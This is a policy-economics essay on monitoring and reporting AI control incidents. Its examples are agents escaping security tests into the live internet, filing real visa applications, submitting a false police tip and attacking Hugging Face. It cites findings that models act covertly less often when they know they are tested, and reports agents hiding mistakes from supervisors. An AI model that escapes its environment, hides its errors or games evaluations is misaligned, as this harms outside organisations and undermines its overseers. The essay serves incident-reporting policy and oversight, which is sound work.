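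Google's incident was part of a larger one. Irregular runs security tests for several developers, and a faulty set-up had connected its test systems to the live internet while the models had been told they were in a simulation. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the breaches disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were all part of this problem. The four companies announced them separately over seven weeks. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Google had been one of the few leading developers that had not disclosed a security lapse. According to Fischer and Presta, Google disclosed the incident only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

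Anthropic disclosed its two cases itself. In the first, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa application, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and 19 to August. The government had processed none of them. In the second case, Anthropic had set a small model to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and the model submitted a false tip on a police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody forwarded it, so the police didn't know about it until Anthropic called, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false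 tip* (2026).

Much of the delay came before the developer knew anything was wrong. Services Australia waited 83 days to be notified by email, and for up to 54 of those days OpenAI had not found the breach. Philadelphia's police waited 81 days. Anthropic was unaware of the problem for about ten weeks of that time and spent only a week or two deciding what to do. A stricter reporting deadline would have shortened only the time between discovery and notification.

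Only one of the victims in these cases, Hugging Face, is known to have raised the alarm itself. It is an AI company with security staff, and the attack on it was large, with 17,600 actions by the company's count. A single odd request to a statistics portal is much harder to spot. The five cases can't show how often incidents happen, because the table leaves out any that nobody found or that a developer found and kept quiet.

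### What a single monitor would save

The natural monopoly test asks whether one organisation could do all this watching more cheaply than many. Suppose that developer *i* pays aᵢ to connect monitoring to its own systems and r for each of its nᵢ transcripts that someone or something reviews. Building the detection tools costs t. If *k* developers each do everything themselves, the total is

Σ(aᵢ + r·nᵢ) + k·t

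With a single monitor, the last term shrinks to t, so merging saves (k − 1)t. The other terms don't change, because the monitor must still connect to every developer's systems and read every transcript.

Suppose, with invented figures, that six developers each spend 5 on connection, 10 on review and 3 on tools, for a total of 108. A single monitor would spend 93, or 14% less, because it would build the tools only once. But the developers could also save that 15 by building the tools jointly and running them separately, and no transcript would leave the company that produced it.

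Known figures suggest that review is the main cost. Anthropic searched 481 million of its own transcripts to find four cases of models reaching the open internet, or about one case per 120 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. OpenAI has put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at more than $500,000 a day, according to a headline on *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small site that tracks such incidents. Review costs grow with the amount of work the agents do and would be about the same whoever employed the reviewers.

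Having a single operator wouldn't reduce connection costs much either, because developers store their records in different forms and run their agents on different internal software. An engineer who knows one company's systems has to learn the next company's from scratch.

Better shared tools could cut the cost of review as well as development. If a shared detector raised fewer false alarms and reduced each developer's review cost in the example from 10 to 8, the six developers would save another 12. That strengthens the case for shared tools, but it doesn't require a single organisation to do the monitoring.

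Shared standards also reduce duplicated work. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to one set of practices. If each developer writes its own list, a firm like Irregular has to follow four. The voluntary federal practices of October 2026 come closer to a common standard. Hoefer says they include keeping tamper-resistant logs, preserving evidence and reconstructing what an agent did. Even with good tools, a company can search such logs later only if it has kept them.

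Sharing carries a risk of common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly independent monitors miss the same incident. Irregular's faulty set-up shows how far a mistake at a shared supplier can spread. If all developers used the same detector, they could all have the same gap, and nobody would have a different detector to find it. Sharing log formats is safer than sharing a detector because it lets anyone apply a second method to the same records.

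### Putting an inspector inside

If outsiders can't install their own instruments, they could use the developer's. An auditor could be embedded in the company with standing access to its logs, or the government could connect directly to those logs. Embedded auditors have precedents in the resident inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at nuclear power plants and the federal bank examiners who work full time inside the largest banks.

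The case for embedding auditors in AI companies is that they could read the records first, whereas outsiders now have to ask about them. In August 2026, Rep. Casar's office wrote to Anthropic about the tests at Irregular, asking whether anyone at either company had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July. An auditor on site could have found out in an afternoon. Anthropic's response didn't address the question, so the office sent a second letter, which also asked whether anyone had collected network logs and whose job it was to read them.

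An auditor would have helped less with the delays. Someone reading OpenAI's security records on 12 August could have alerted Services Australia up to 29 days earlier, but could have shortened the preceding 54 days only with the power to order a search. In Philadelphia, an auditor would have cut the delay of nearly twelve weeks by a week or two. The power to make a company search is therefore worth more than the right to read what it has already found, though it also costs more because somebody has to pay for the search.

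Privacy is the most obvious objection. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their lawsuits and their employers' plans. A government with live access to those conversations could use it for ordinary surveillance, and outsiders would find it hard to check a promise not to. Limiting access to transcripts from training, testing and a company's internal work would avoid much of this problem. All five incidents in the table took place in those settings, so an auditor could have examined the relevant transcripts without opening any customer's chats. This narrower access would miss incidents among customers, where the main witnesses would still be the business using the model and the victim.

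Security is harder to deal with. Every extra person or connection with access to a developer's systems gives spies and thieves another way in. The logs are also sensitive, because a record of how an agent got into a website could help someone else get in. Anthropic left the names of the organisations its models had reached out of *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in those organisations' systems. A central store of such records from every developer would be a very attractive target. Reading them on the developer's premises is safer than copying them to a government server, which is a reason to prefer the auditor to the direct connection.

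Embedded auditors also do little for other countries. An American inspector at OpenAI might have told the US government about the Medicare portal in August, but would have had no duty to tell the Australian government. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google committed to layers of controls and audits. An auditor hired by a company may see the same logs as a government inspector, but the company can decline to hire it again.

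Auditing seems to have a similar cost structure to the rest of detection, since twenty companies need about twenty times as many resident inspectors as one. A single inspectorate could save some money by sharing training and moving inspectors between sites, but most of the expense would remain local. Moving inspectors would also keep them from growing too close to the staff they watch.

### Total effort or the weakest contributor

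Even if every large developer monitored itself well, others might not. Whether that undermines the whole system depends on how the separate efforts combine, a question the economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). Economists had generally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute, as when households chip in for a siren. Under that assumption, extra effort from anyone makes up for somebody else's neglect.

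Hirshleifer pointed out that some public goods depend on the smallest contribution. He described a low-lying island where each citizen owns a slice of land running down to the coast and builds the sea wall along it. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so everyone's protection is the height of that section, min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), and raising a higher one adds nothing. Free-riding is less tempting here than with the siren, because the neighbours' sections can't protect an islander who builds too low. Hirshleifer also described goods that depend on the single best effort, max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

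All of these apply to AI detection, depending on its purpose. Discovering that a type of fault exists depends on the best single effort. Once one party had traced the problem at Irregular, the other affected developers only needed to be told. Estimating how common a fault is depends more on total effort, because every additional transcript adds to the sample.

A gap in one developer's monitoring lets through only that developer's incidents, while one low section of the sea wall floods the entire island. Preventing harm still resembles the sea wall in one way, because strong monitoring at one developer doesn't make up for a gap at another. Hugging Face gained nothing in July from whatever monitoring Anthropic or Google applied to their own agents, because the attack came from OpenAI.

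A rough formula shows what follows. Let rᵢ be the chance that developer *i*'s agents do something disastrous in a year if nobody stops them, and dᵢ the share of such events that monitoring catches in time. When the risks are small and independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about

Σ rᵢ(1 − dᵢ)

The total undetected risk is the sum of each developer's undetected risk, so every developer's monitoring matters, but one developer with dangerous agents and no monitoring can account for most of the total. If five large developers each have a 2% risk and catch 90% of it, their combined undetected risk is 1%. A sixth developer with equally dangerous agents and no monitoring adds another 2%, for a total of 3%. Raising the first five from 90% to 95% lowers the total to 2.5%, while raising only the sixth from zero to 50% lowers it to 2%.

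If the sixth developer's agents are only a tenth as dangerous, the order reverses. Improving the five large developers cuts the total from 1.2% to 0.7%, while improving the small one cuts it only to 1.1%. Whether to watch the leaders more closely or extend the watch to everyone therefore depends on how capable the unwatched systems are, which changes from year to year.

Many of the unwatched systems are open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Whoever runs the model decides whether to keep transcripts and can remove any monitoring that came with it. A platform such as Hugging Face can count downloads but can't see what people do with the files, so an embedded auditor or a central monitor of developers would have no logs to read.

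Small developers have logs, but a firm of thirty people may not be able to afford to build and connect a monitoring system. Free shared tools would help small developers more than they would help OpenAI, because such tools would otherwise take up a larger share of a small firm's budget. Neither these tools nor anything similar would reach someone who runs an open-weight model with monitoring deliberately switched off.

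Neither gap can be left to close by itself, as a gap in Hirshleifer's sea wall might. An islander who builds the wall too low floods his own land, but a developer that monitors too little mainly exposes other people, and may not hear about it for months. Incidents that start with these users and firms have to be detected largely on the computers an agent reaches. Hugging Face could catch the agent attacking it without knowing whose it was, and the same defences would have worked against an open-weight model run on someone's own computer. Services Australia's experience suggests that most organisations are far from that standard. Helping them reach it would do more to detect incidents involving open-weight models than adding another monitor at the big developers.

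### When looking changes what there is to find

A developer that must report whatever it finds may decide to look less hard. Suppose that a search costs $1 million and has an even chance of turning up an incident, and that finding one early is worth $4 million to the company because it can fix the fault. The search is worth an expected $2 million, so the company runs it and gains $1 million on average. Now suppose that the company must report every incident it finds to a regulator, and that each report costs it $3 million in lost business and legal trouble. The search is then worth an expected $500,000, which is less than it costs, so the company is better off not searching.

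Outside detection can restore a company's incentive to search for incidents. If victims would discover half of the incidents anyway, and each discovery would cost the company $6 million, then not searching has an expected cost of $1.5 million. Searching would then have a net cost of $500,000, so it is cheaper. These figures are invented, but the 2026 record suggests that victims notice incidents too rarely to put much pressure on companies.

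There is no direct evidence that reporting duties discourage AI developers from looking for incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic ran enormous searches in the summer and autumn of 2026 and published embarrassing results, but they did so after the Hugging Face breach had become public, and Fischer and Presta note that no US federal law clearly required them to report such events. The searches show that companies will look hard under public scrutiny, but not what they would do under a strict duty to report when no recent incident had drawn attention. A rule could limit the problem by requiring developers to search as well as report, for instance by keeping logs for a set time and searching them on a schedule. An inspector could then check whether a search took place even if it found nothing.

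Models may also react to being tested. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that language models behaved covertly less often when they were aware of being tested. A clean test result may therefore be weaker evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use than it appears. Concealment has also occurred outside experiments. According to Wheatley, the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 included cases of agents hiding their mistakes from the people supervising them.

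Models can also make the opposite error and mistake the real world for a test. The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Claude Accessed Real Organizations During AI Security Testing* describes this error in the Anthropic incidents at Irregular. One model found evidence that the systems were real but continued because it concluded that they were a deliberate part of the exercise. Another briefly considered whether it had reached the internet, then decided that it was still in a simulation. Ordinary monitoring of live activity is the natural check on both errors because it doesn't depend on whether a model takes its surroundings to be real.

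These reactions make it risky for an AI monitor to follow the European flood system in publishing exactly what it looks for. A complete list of the patterns that trigger an alarm would help any developer that wanted to avoid finding a problem, and it could end up in the next model's training data. The most effective detection tools may therefore have to be a club good, available only to vetted members. The small developers who would gain most from free tools are also the hardest to vet.

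## Reporting: why developers withhold incidents and what makes them share

A developer that finds an incident can choose whether to tell anyone outside the company, whereas an automatic river gauge transmits every reading. Most of the harm from disclosure falls on the developer. Customers may leave, victims may sue, regulators may investigate, and the description of the fault may help a competitor or an attacker. The benefit goes mainly to other developers, who can check their own systems for the same fault. Reporting therefore has the same free-rider problem as the radio station, with the added deterrent that contributing means admitting a failure.

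### The incentive to withhold

Suppose developers A and B have each found a fault that probably exists in the other's systems too. Reporting a fault costs the reporter $3 million in legal trouble and lost business, and saves the other developer $5 million. These figures are invented, and the table shows the results in millions of dollars.

| | B reports | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 3, B gains 5 |
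| A withholds | A gains 5, B loses 3 | Neither gains anything |

A is $3 million better off withholding whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both withhold, even though each would be $2 million better off if both reported. With five developers, one report would save the other four a total of $20 million, but the reporter would still lose $3 million, so each developer would still withhold.

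Economists studied a similar problem in the early 2000s, after the US government had encouraged companies to set up industry centres for sharing information about computer security. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. A firm's chance of a breach depends on its own spending and on how much of the other firm's knowledge reaches it. Firm 1 chooses its spending x₁ to minimise

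p(x₁, θ₂x₂)·L + x₁

Here L is the loss from a breach, p is the probability of a breach, and θ₂ is the fraction of firm 2's security knowledge that it shares, from 0 to 1. Gordon and colleagues find that firms spend less on security when they share information. Their security may rise or fall, but any given level of security costs less, so both firms gain. Without a further incentive, however, each firm will try to use the other's information and withhold its own.

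Suppose, for example, that a breach costs a firm $100 million and that the chance of one is 1/(1 + s), where s is the security work the firm can draw on, in millions of dollars. A firm on its own does best by spending $9 million, which leaves a 10% chance of a breach and a total expected cost of $19 million. If two firms share all their work, each can get the same protection by spending $4.5 million, which lowers its total expected cost to $14.5 million. But if firm 1 keeps its work to itself while firm 2 goes on sharing, firm 2 has to spend the full $9 million, and its cost goes back up to $19 million. Firm 1 can draw on all of firm 2's work and spend nothing, so its cost drops to $10 million. In this example, free-riding alone is enough to stop firms from sharing, even though sharing doesn't lose them any customers or lawsuits.

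Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* by including customers in their model. Two firms with similar products decide how much to spend on security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. Better security attracts customers, but sharing information risks leaking it. In this model sharing and spending reinforce each other, whereas in the earlier one sharing lets firms spend less on security. Sharing is also worth more to large firms and to firms whose products are close substitutes, partly because better security eases price competition.

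The leading AI developers are large and sell similar products, so under Gal-Or and Ghose's model they should be keen to share information about incidents. But that prediction depends on customers rewarding better security, and customers who read that a developer's agent broke into another company's systems may switch to a rival. The prediction is more plausible if only the shared body learns about the incident and customers notice only that the products are safer.

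### Why companies did not join the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Its founder, Sean McGregor, began work on it in late 2018 and expected companies and governments to collect and share their own incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that this hasn't happened as the founders hoped, and he attributes this to liability in the case of companies.

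To win damages under tort law, a claimant has to establish a harm. A company that catalogues AI incidents creates a list of harms, often with their causes, which the other side in a lawsuit can demand to see through a procedure called discovery. The companies whose staff can best explain a failure therefore have the most reason not to put the explanation in writing. Hoefer similarly points out that candid reports to government set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor also needs to establish.

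McGregor thinks the legal risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaiting the outcome. Character.AI, a chatbot company, settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits.

Companies still record failures under other names, such as bug reports and user complaints. McGregor advises them to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn the records into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This would probably make each company's products safer, but it would help other developers much less, because a company that has arranged its records to keep them out of court is unlikely to report them to a shared body.

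McGregor has spent years trying to get companies to contribute, so this account deserves some weight. However, it is not a survey, and it doesn't separate the fear of lawsuits from the fear of losing customers. That distinction matters because a promise of legal protection would help only with the fear of lawsuits.

McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents. Governments have long collected security data, including through the CVE system, which gives publicly known software flaws a standard reference number. Most people accept that collecting this data helps both companies and the public. Collecting data on harmful products is more contentious because it can increase the liabilities of powerful companies. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had to fight for its power to gather and publish such data, and that power is still in dispute. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced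 in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports.

Reporting is easier in security, partly because the company reporting a break-in is usually the victim. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, announced it within three days of its end. OpenAI, whose agent was the intruder in the Medicare case, took 29 days to tell the Australian agency. Both incidents fit this pattern, though two cases are weak evidence for it.

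Control incidents do not fit neatly into either category. The attack on Hugging Face was clearly a security incident, but when Anthropic's model filed visa applications on a live government site, the State Department said its systems were never compromised. Both incidents began when an agent left its test environment, yet a government that collected only reports of security incidents would hear about the attack and might miss the visa applications. Starting with security is a sensible way to get a law passed, but the law should at least cover control incidents that involve no hacking.

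### How aviation got pilots to report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge on the same approach. United had told its own pilots about the near miss, but TWA's crew didn't know.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since, with most of the funding coming from the FAA.

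A pilot, controller or mechanic who sees something go wrong sends NASA a report. Safety analysts read it and may phone the reporter for details. They then date-stamp the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, send it back, and remove anything from the rest that could identify the people involved. The remaining text goes into a public database. If the analysts see an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

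People who report to NASA get two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use a NASA report as evidence against the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it may still record a finding against the pilot but will waive the fine or suspension, provided the pilot reported to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and the waiver isn't available to anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

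NASA has received more than two million reports, with around 100,000 in a typical recent year, so aviation workers clearly trust the system. The number of accidents it has prevented is harder to show, because flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons, including better aircraft and cockpit warning systems. The reports are also voluntary, so their number doesn't show how often a hazard occurs.

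A change in Danish law gives better evidence on reporting itself. In 2001 parliament required air traffic controllers to report incidents, and promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment if they did so within 72 hours. The promise excluded accidents, sabotage and negligence caused by drink or drugs. Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, a safety group of airlines and governments. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose less, from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50, so most of the new reports concerned other matters. Denmark introduced the duty and the immunity together, so we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed.

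Copying this system for AI would run into three difficulties.

1. A pilot is one of hundreds of thousands, so removing a name and a flight number hides the reporter fairly well. There are only a few leading AI developers. Anyone in the industry who read about an agent escaping from one of Irregular's tests could have narrowed the source down to four companies.
2. The immunity protects individuals from their regulator. It does nothing to stop passengers from suing the airline, and lawsuits are what McGregor thinks AI companies fear.
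3. Accidents are excluded. For AI, a promise on the same terms would cover near misses and minor breaches, and the most serious incidents would need rules of their own.

Near misses are still a good place to start, because they have no victims to compensate. The report of the United crew's near miss in 1974 could have saved 92 people if it had reached one more airline.

### What developers must report now

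The United States has no clear federal duty to report breakouts, but three states and the European Union have passed reporting laws. The table draws mainly on Fischer and Presta.

| Source of the demand | What developers must report | Deadline | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Binding |
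| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Binding from the start of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Binding from the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Binding |
| White House Super Intelligence Force | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | None |

The thresholds matter more than the deadlines. California's statute covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

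- tampering with or stealing a model's trained parameters, if death or injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

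Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met this standard. New York and Illinois will cut the reporting deadline by four-fifths, but the shorter deadline will apply to incidents that haven't happened yet.

The European threshold is less clear. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. The European Commission says cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance isn't binding. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also accept reporting deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to health or property, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

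The federal demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up in late September 2026. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its leaders as refusing to tolerate “delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility”. The leaders didn't specify a penalty, and they discussed no new laws or rules at their first formal meeting. They assigned one of their members, defence under-secretary Emil Michael, to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

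That month, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices recommending that developers coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies also recommended that outsiders have a way to report incidents to developers, which might have helped a victim that couldn't tell whose agent it was dealing with. According to Hoefer, the document gives developers channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to all three agencies.

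Even the agencies' descriptions of what to report differ slightly. In the joint document, an event can be a control incident whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. The press release from NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions “with real-world impacts”. A developer whose agent had copied itself to an unauthorised internal server could read the press release and conclude that it had nothing to report.

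### How California and the EU handled the Hugging Face breach

According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, California officials said OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The breach injured nobody, which ruled out most of the statutory categories.

OpenAI notified the European authorities. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Whether OpenAI was required to report at all remains unsettled.

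OpenAI's experience may discourage other developers from reporting. The company owed no report in California, but in Europe it filed one that the law may not have required, and an investigation followed. The breach was already public, so the AI Office might well have investigated anyway, and a regulator can't accept inadequate reports just to encourage more of them. But a developer with an incident that nobody else knows about could reasonably decide that it is safer to read the definition narrowly.

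Neither system was set up to spread lessons from incidents. GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. It recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, where all five of the 2026 incidents described earlier took place.

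A different kind of reporting threshold would not depend on harm. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that before releasing a frontier AI system to the public, developers make a "national security case", a set of claims about why the system is safe to deploy. An incident would then be any event that weakens one of those claims. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency would have the power to obtain the information it needed to investigate. If a developer had claimed that its agents couldn't leave their test environment, an escape would count as an incident even if it hurt no one. But developers would write the claims, and a vague claim is hard to contradict. The proposal also excludes systems not yet deployed to the public unless the developer has already made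 claims about its tests.

### Washington turns towards leniency

In September 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not act as a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). Two months later, the Super Intelligence Force was discussing something similar to a liability shield.

Accounts of the Force's private meeting on 12 November differ. The fullest, 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), is in Chinese and relies on an official who asked for anonymity. According to this official, the Force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months or longer so that AI companies would report major security incidents. It argued that the old standards for taking action might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information. In a Reuters report, carried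 in The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), the Force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, rather than AI companies, could describe attacks on them without fearing legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) notes that Reuters described possible approaches, not a new rule or legal protection.

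A written policy followed in a memo dated 7 December. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, reports that agencies are to spend the next year encouraging companies to voluntarily share information about cyber threats, including incidents they have no duty to disclose. They should also review their rules and propose ways to reduce the liability companies can face for reporting. Companies must still fix the weaknesses they report.

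The memo is a first step towards a safe harbour, a legal promise that a report made in good faith will not be used against the reporter, or will reduce the penalty. So far, agencies have only been asked to propose such promises. The request concerns cyber threats, so it may not cover an AI agent that sends a false tip to the police. Federal agencies can promise not to penalise a company themselves, but they can't stop a victim from suing it, and they can't bind California or the European Union. If McGregor's account of the risks is right, the memo does little about the main one.

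Since 2015, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act has offered firmer protection for some information. It lets companies exchange technical signs of an attack with one another and with the government, and protects them from liability for doing so. It is due to expire on 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections extended to 2035. The Act is better suited to sharing lists of hostile internet addresses than accounts of why a developer's own agent misbehaved, so renewing it would solve only part of the problem.

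### The trade commission's investigation

While the Force was considering leniency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating two of the companies whose reports the Force wanted. The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

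The FTC may have good reason to investigate. A company that misleads customers about its safeguards shouldn't escape scrutiny just because it also reported an incident. But the investigation could discourage reporting, because any internal account of a failure could become evidence. Nobody has yet shown that it has reduced reporting, and companies that withheld incidents because of it would be unlikely to say so.

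The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four leaders of the Force. A developer that sends a candid report to the Force's new system would therefore be sharing it with the head of the agency investigating the industry. The FAA found in 1975 that pilots were reluctant to confess under this kind of arrangement.

The other possible recipients have problems too. The NSA is an intelligence agency, which may worry foreign customers in particular. NIST's AI centre, CAISSI, is closer to NASA's role because it sets standards and doesn't punish anyone. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence. A company would want to know who else might read its report before confiding in the centre.

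### Duties and promises work better together

The payoff table shows why neither leniency nor a legal duty is likely to be enough. Even if a safe harbour cut the cost of reporting from $3 million to $500,000, each developer would still do better by withholding, because its report would benefit only the other developer.

Now suppose instead that developers have a duty to report, with a fine of F for failing to do so and a chance q that the authorities find out. A developer that cares only about money will report if

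qF > c

where c is the cost of reporting. If c is $3 million and q is 10%, the fine has to exceed $30 million. With a safe harbour that lowers c to $500,000, a fine of just over $5 million is enough. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. At a 10% chance of detection, that wouldn't persuade the developer in either case, and without the safe harbour it would fall short even if detection were certain. Real companies also care about their reputations and about obeying the law, so the formula exaggerates the problem, but it explains why Denmark's combination of compulsion and immunity makes economic sense.

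A duty to report may lead a company to look less hard for incidents, as the example of the million-dollar search showed. Immunity can weaken that incentive by making reports less damaging to the company. Raising the fine for withholding doesn't, because the company can't withhold something it never found.

Purely voluntary reporting has done better than the payoff table predicts. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, and OpenAI has published technical findings and submitted to an outside investigation. Public attention probably helped, since a company that expects exposure loses less by reporting an incident itself. But that attention may fade, and Google's incident became public only after a newspaper asked about it. Voluntary reports are also a poor measure of how common incidents are, because the most open company can look like the most dangerous.

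Voluntary arrangements are better suited than legal requirements to sharing the lessons of an incident. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a May workshop, separates information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments, while reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority. A law can require a developer to state within three days that an agent has escaped and what it reached. Requiring a frank engineering discussion of why it escaped is much harder, because a company can comply by submitting a bland document.

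### Does immunity protect careless companies?

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, so removing it could cause more incidents than the extra reports would prevent. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center opposes a Senate proposal to limit technology firms' liability and state enforcement against them. It objects partly to the timing, because AI is adding to the threats to people's data. It would also be unfair if a small business damaged by a developer's AI agent lost its claim because the developer had reported the incident.

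How serious the objection is depends on what the promise protects. If it protects only the report, a victim can still sue, obtain the agent's logs and question the engineers under oath. Reporting therefore leaves the developer no better or worse off than saying nothing. If the promise protects the developer from liability for the incident itself, the incentive to report is much stronger, but the victim can't recover damages from the developer. A careless company could even report everything promptly just to avoid liability.

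NASA's aviation reporting system limits abuse by refusing protection for deliberate violations and restricting the penalty waiver for repeat offenders. Similar limits would work for AI. A regulator could reduce its own penalties for a prompt and complete report, leave victims' legal claims intact, and deny the reduction to a developer that had previously failed to fix the same fault. Some companies would still withhold reports for fear of lawsuits, but that seems better than making victims give up compensation so that the industry can learn from its incidents.

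American law has a precedent for separating investigations from lawsuits. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, and plaintiffs suing for damages can't use its official conclusions as evidence, but they can use the facts its investigators uncover. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Its reports could have the same status.

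Changes in liability law could affect developers' willingness to report incidents. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, describes growing support for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took proper care, but also sees drawbacks, including for open-source AI. Under strict liability, a plaintiff would no longer need to prove that engineers had ignored a warning, so an honest account of their mistakes would do the company less damage in court. But if the victim didn't know who had caused the harm, the report would reveal whom to sue. Strict liability would therefore make companies more willing to explain incidents that were already public, and possibly less willing to disclose others.

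### What a shared body needs in law

A shared body could start receiving voluntary reports immediately, but it would probably get only the ones that companies were already willing to publish. To get the others, it needs a statute, because a memo can't do several of the things required.

The most important way to encourage sharing is to limit how a report can be used and who can obtain it. Regulators should not be able to use the report to penalise the sender, and plaintiffs and journalists should not be able to obtain it from the shared body. California already exempts incident reports from its public-records law. The protection should cover only the report, so that the logs and the engineers' testimony remain available from the company. Otherwise developers could protect evidence from disclosure by including it in a report.

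The protection also has to last. The government might still have a report on file after the 12-month policy that protected it has ended, and a company's lawyers will take that into account when they advise it. A statute is harder to reverse, and Congress can choose to make it bind state agencies and private plaintiffs, though not foreign governments. After the Medicare breach, a report to an American body would not have protected against an Australian inquiry, so developers that operate worldwide will need matching promises from other countries, or will report with those inquiries in mind.

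Developers should have to report a breach of their controls whether or not anyone was hurt. A short notice could be due within days of discovery and a fuller account later, so that a company has no excuse to wait until its investigation is finished before telling the victim. The developer should notify the victim directly, because sending the notice through the shared body would add another inbox where it could go unread.

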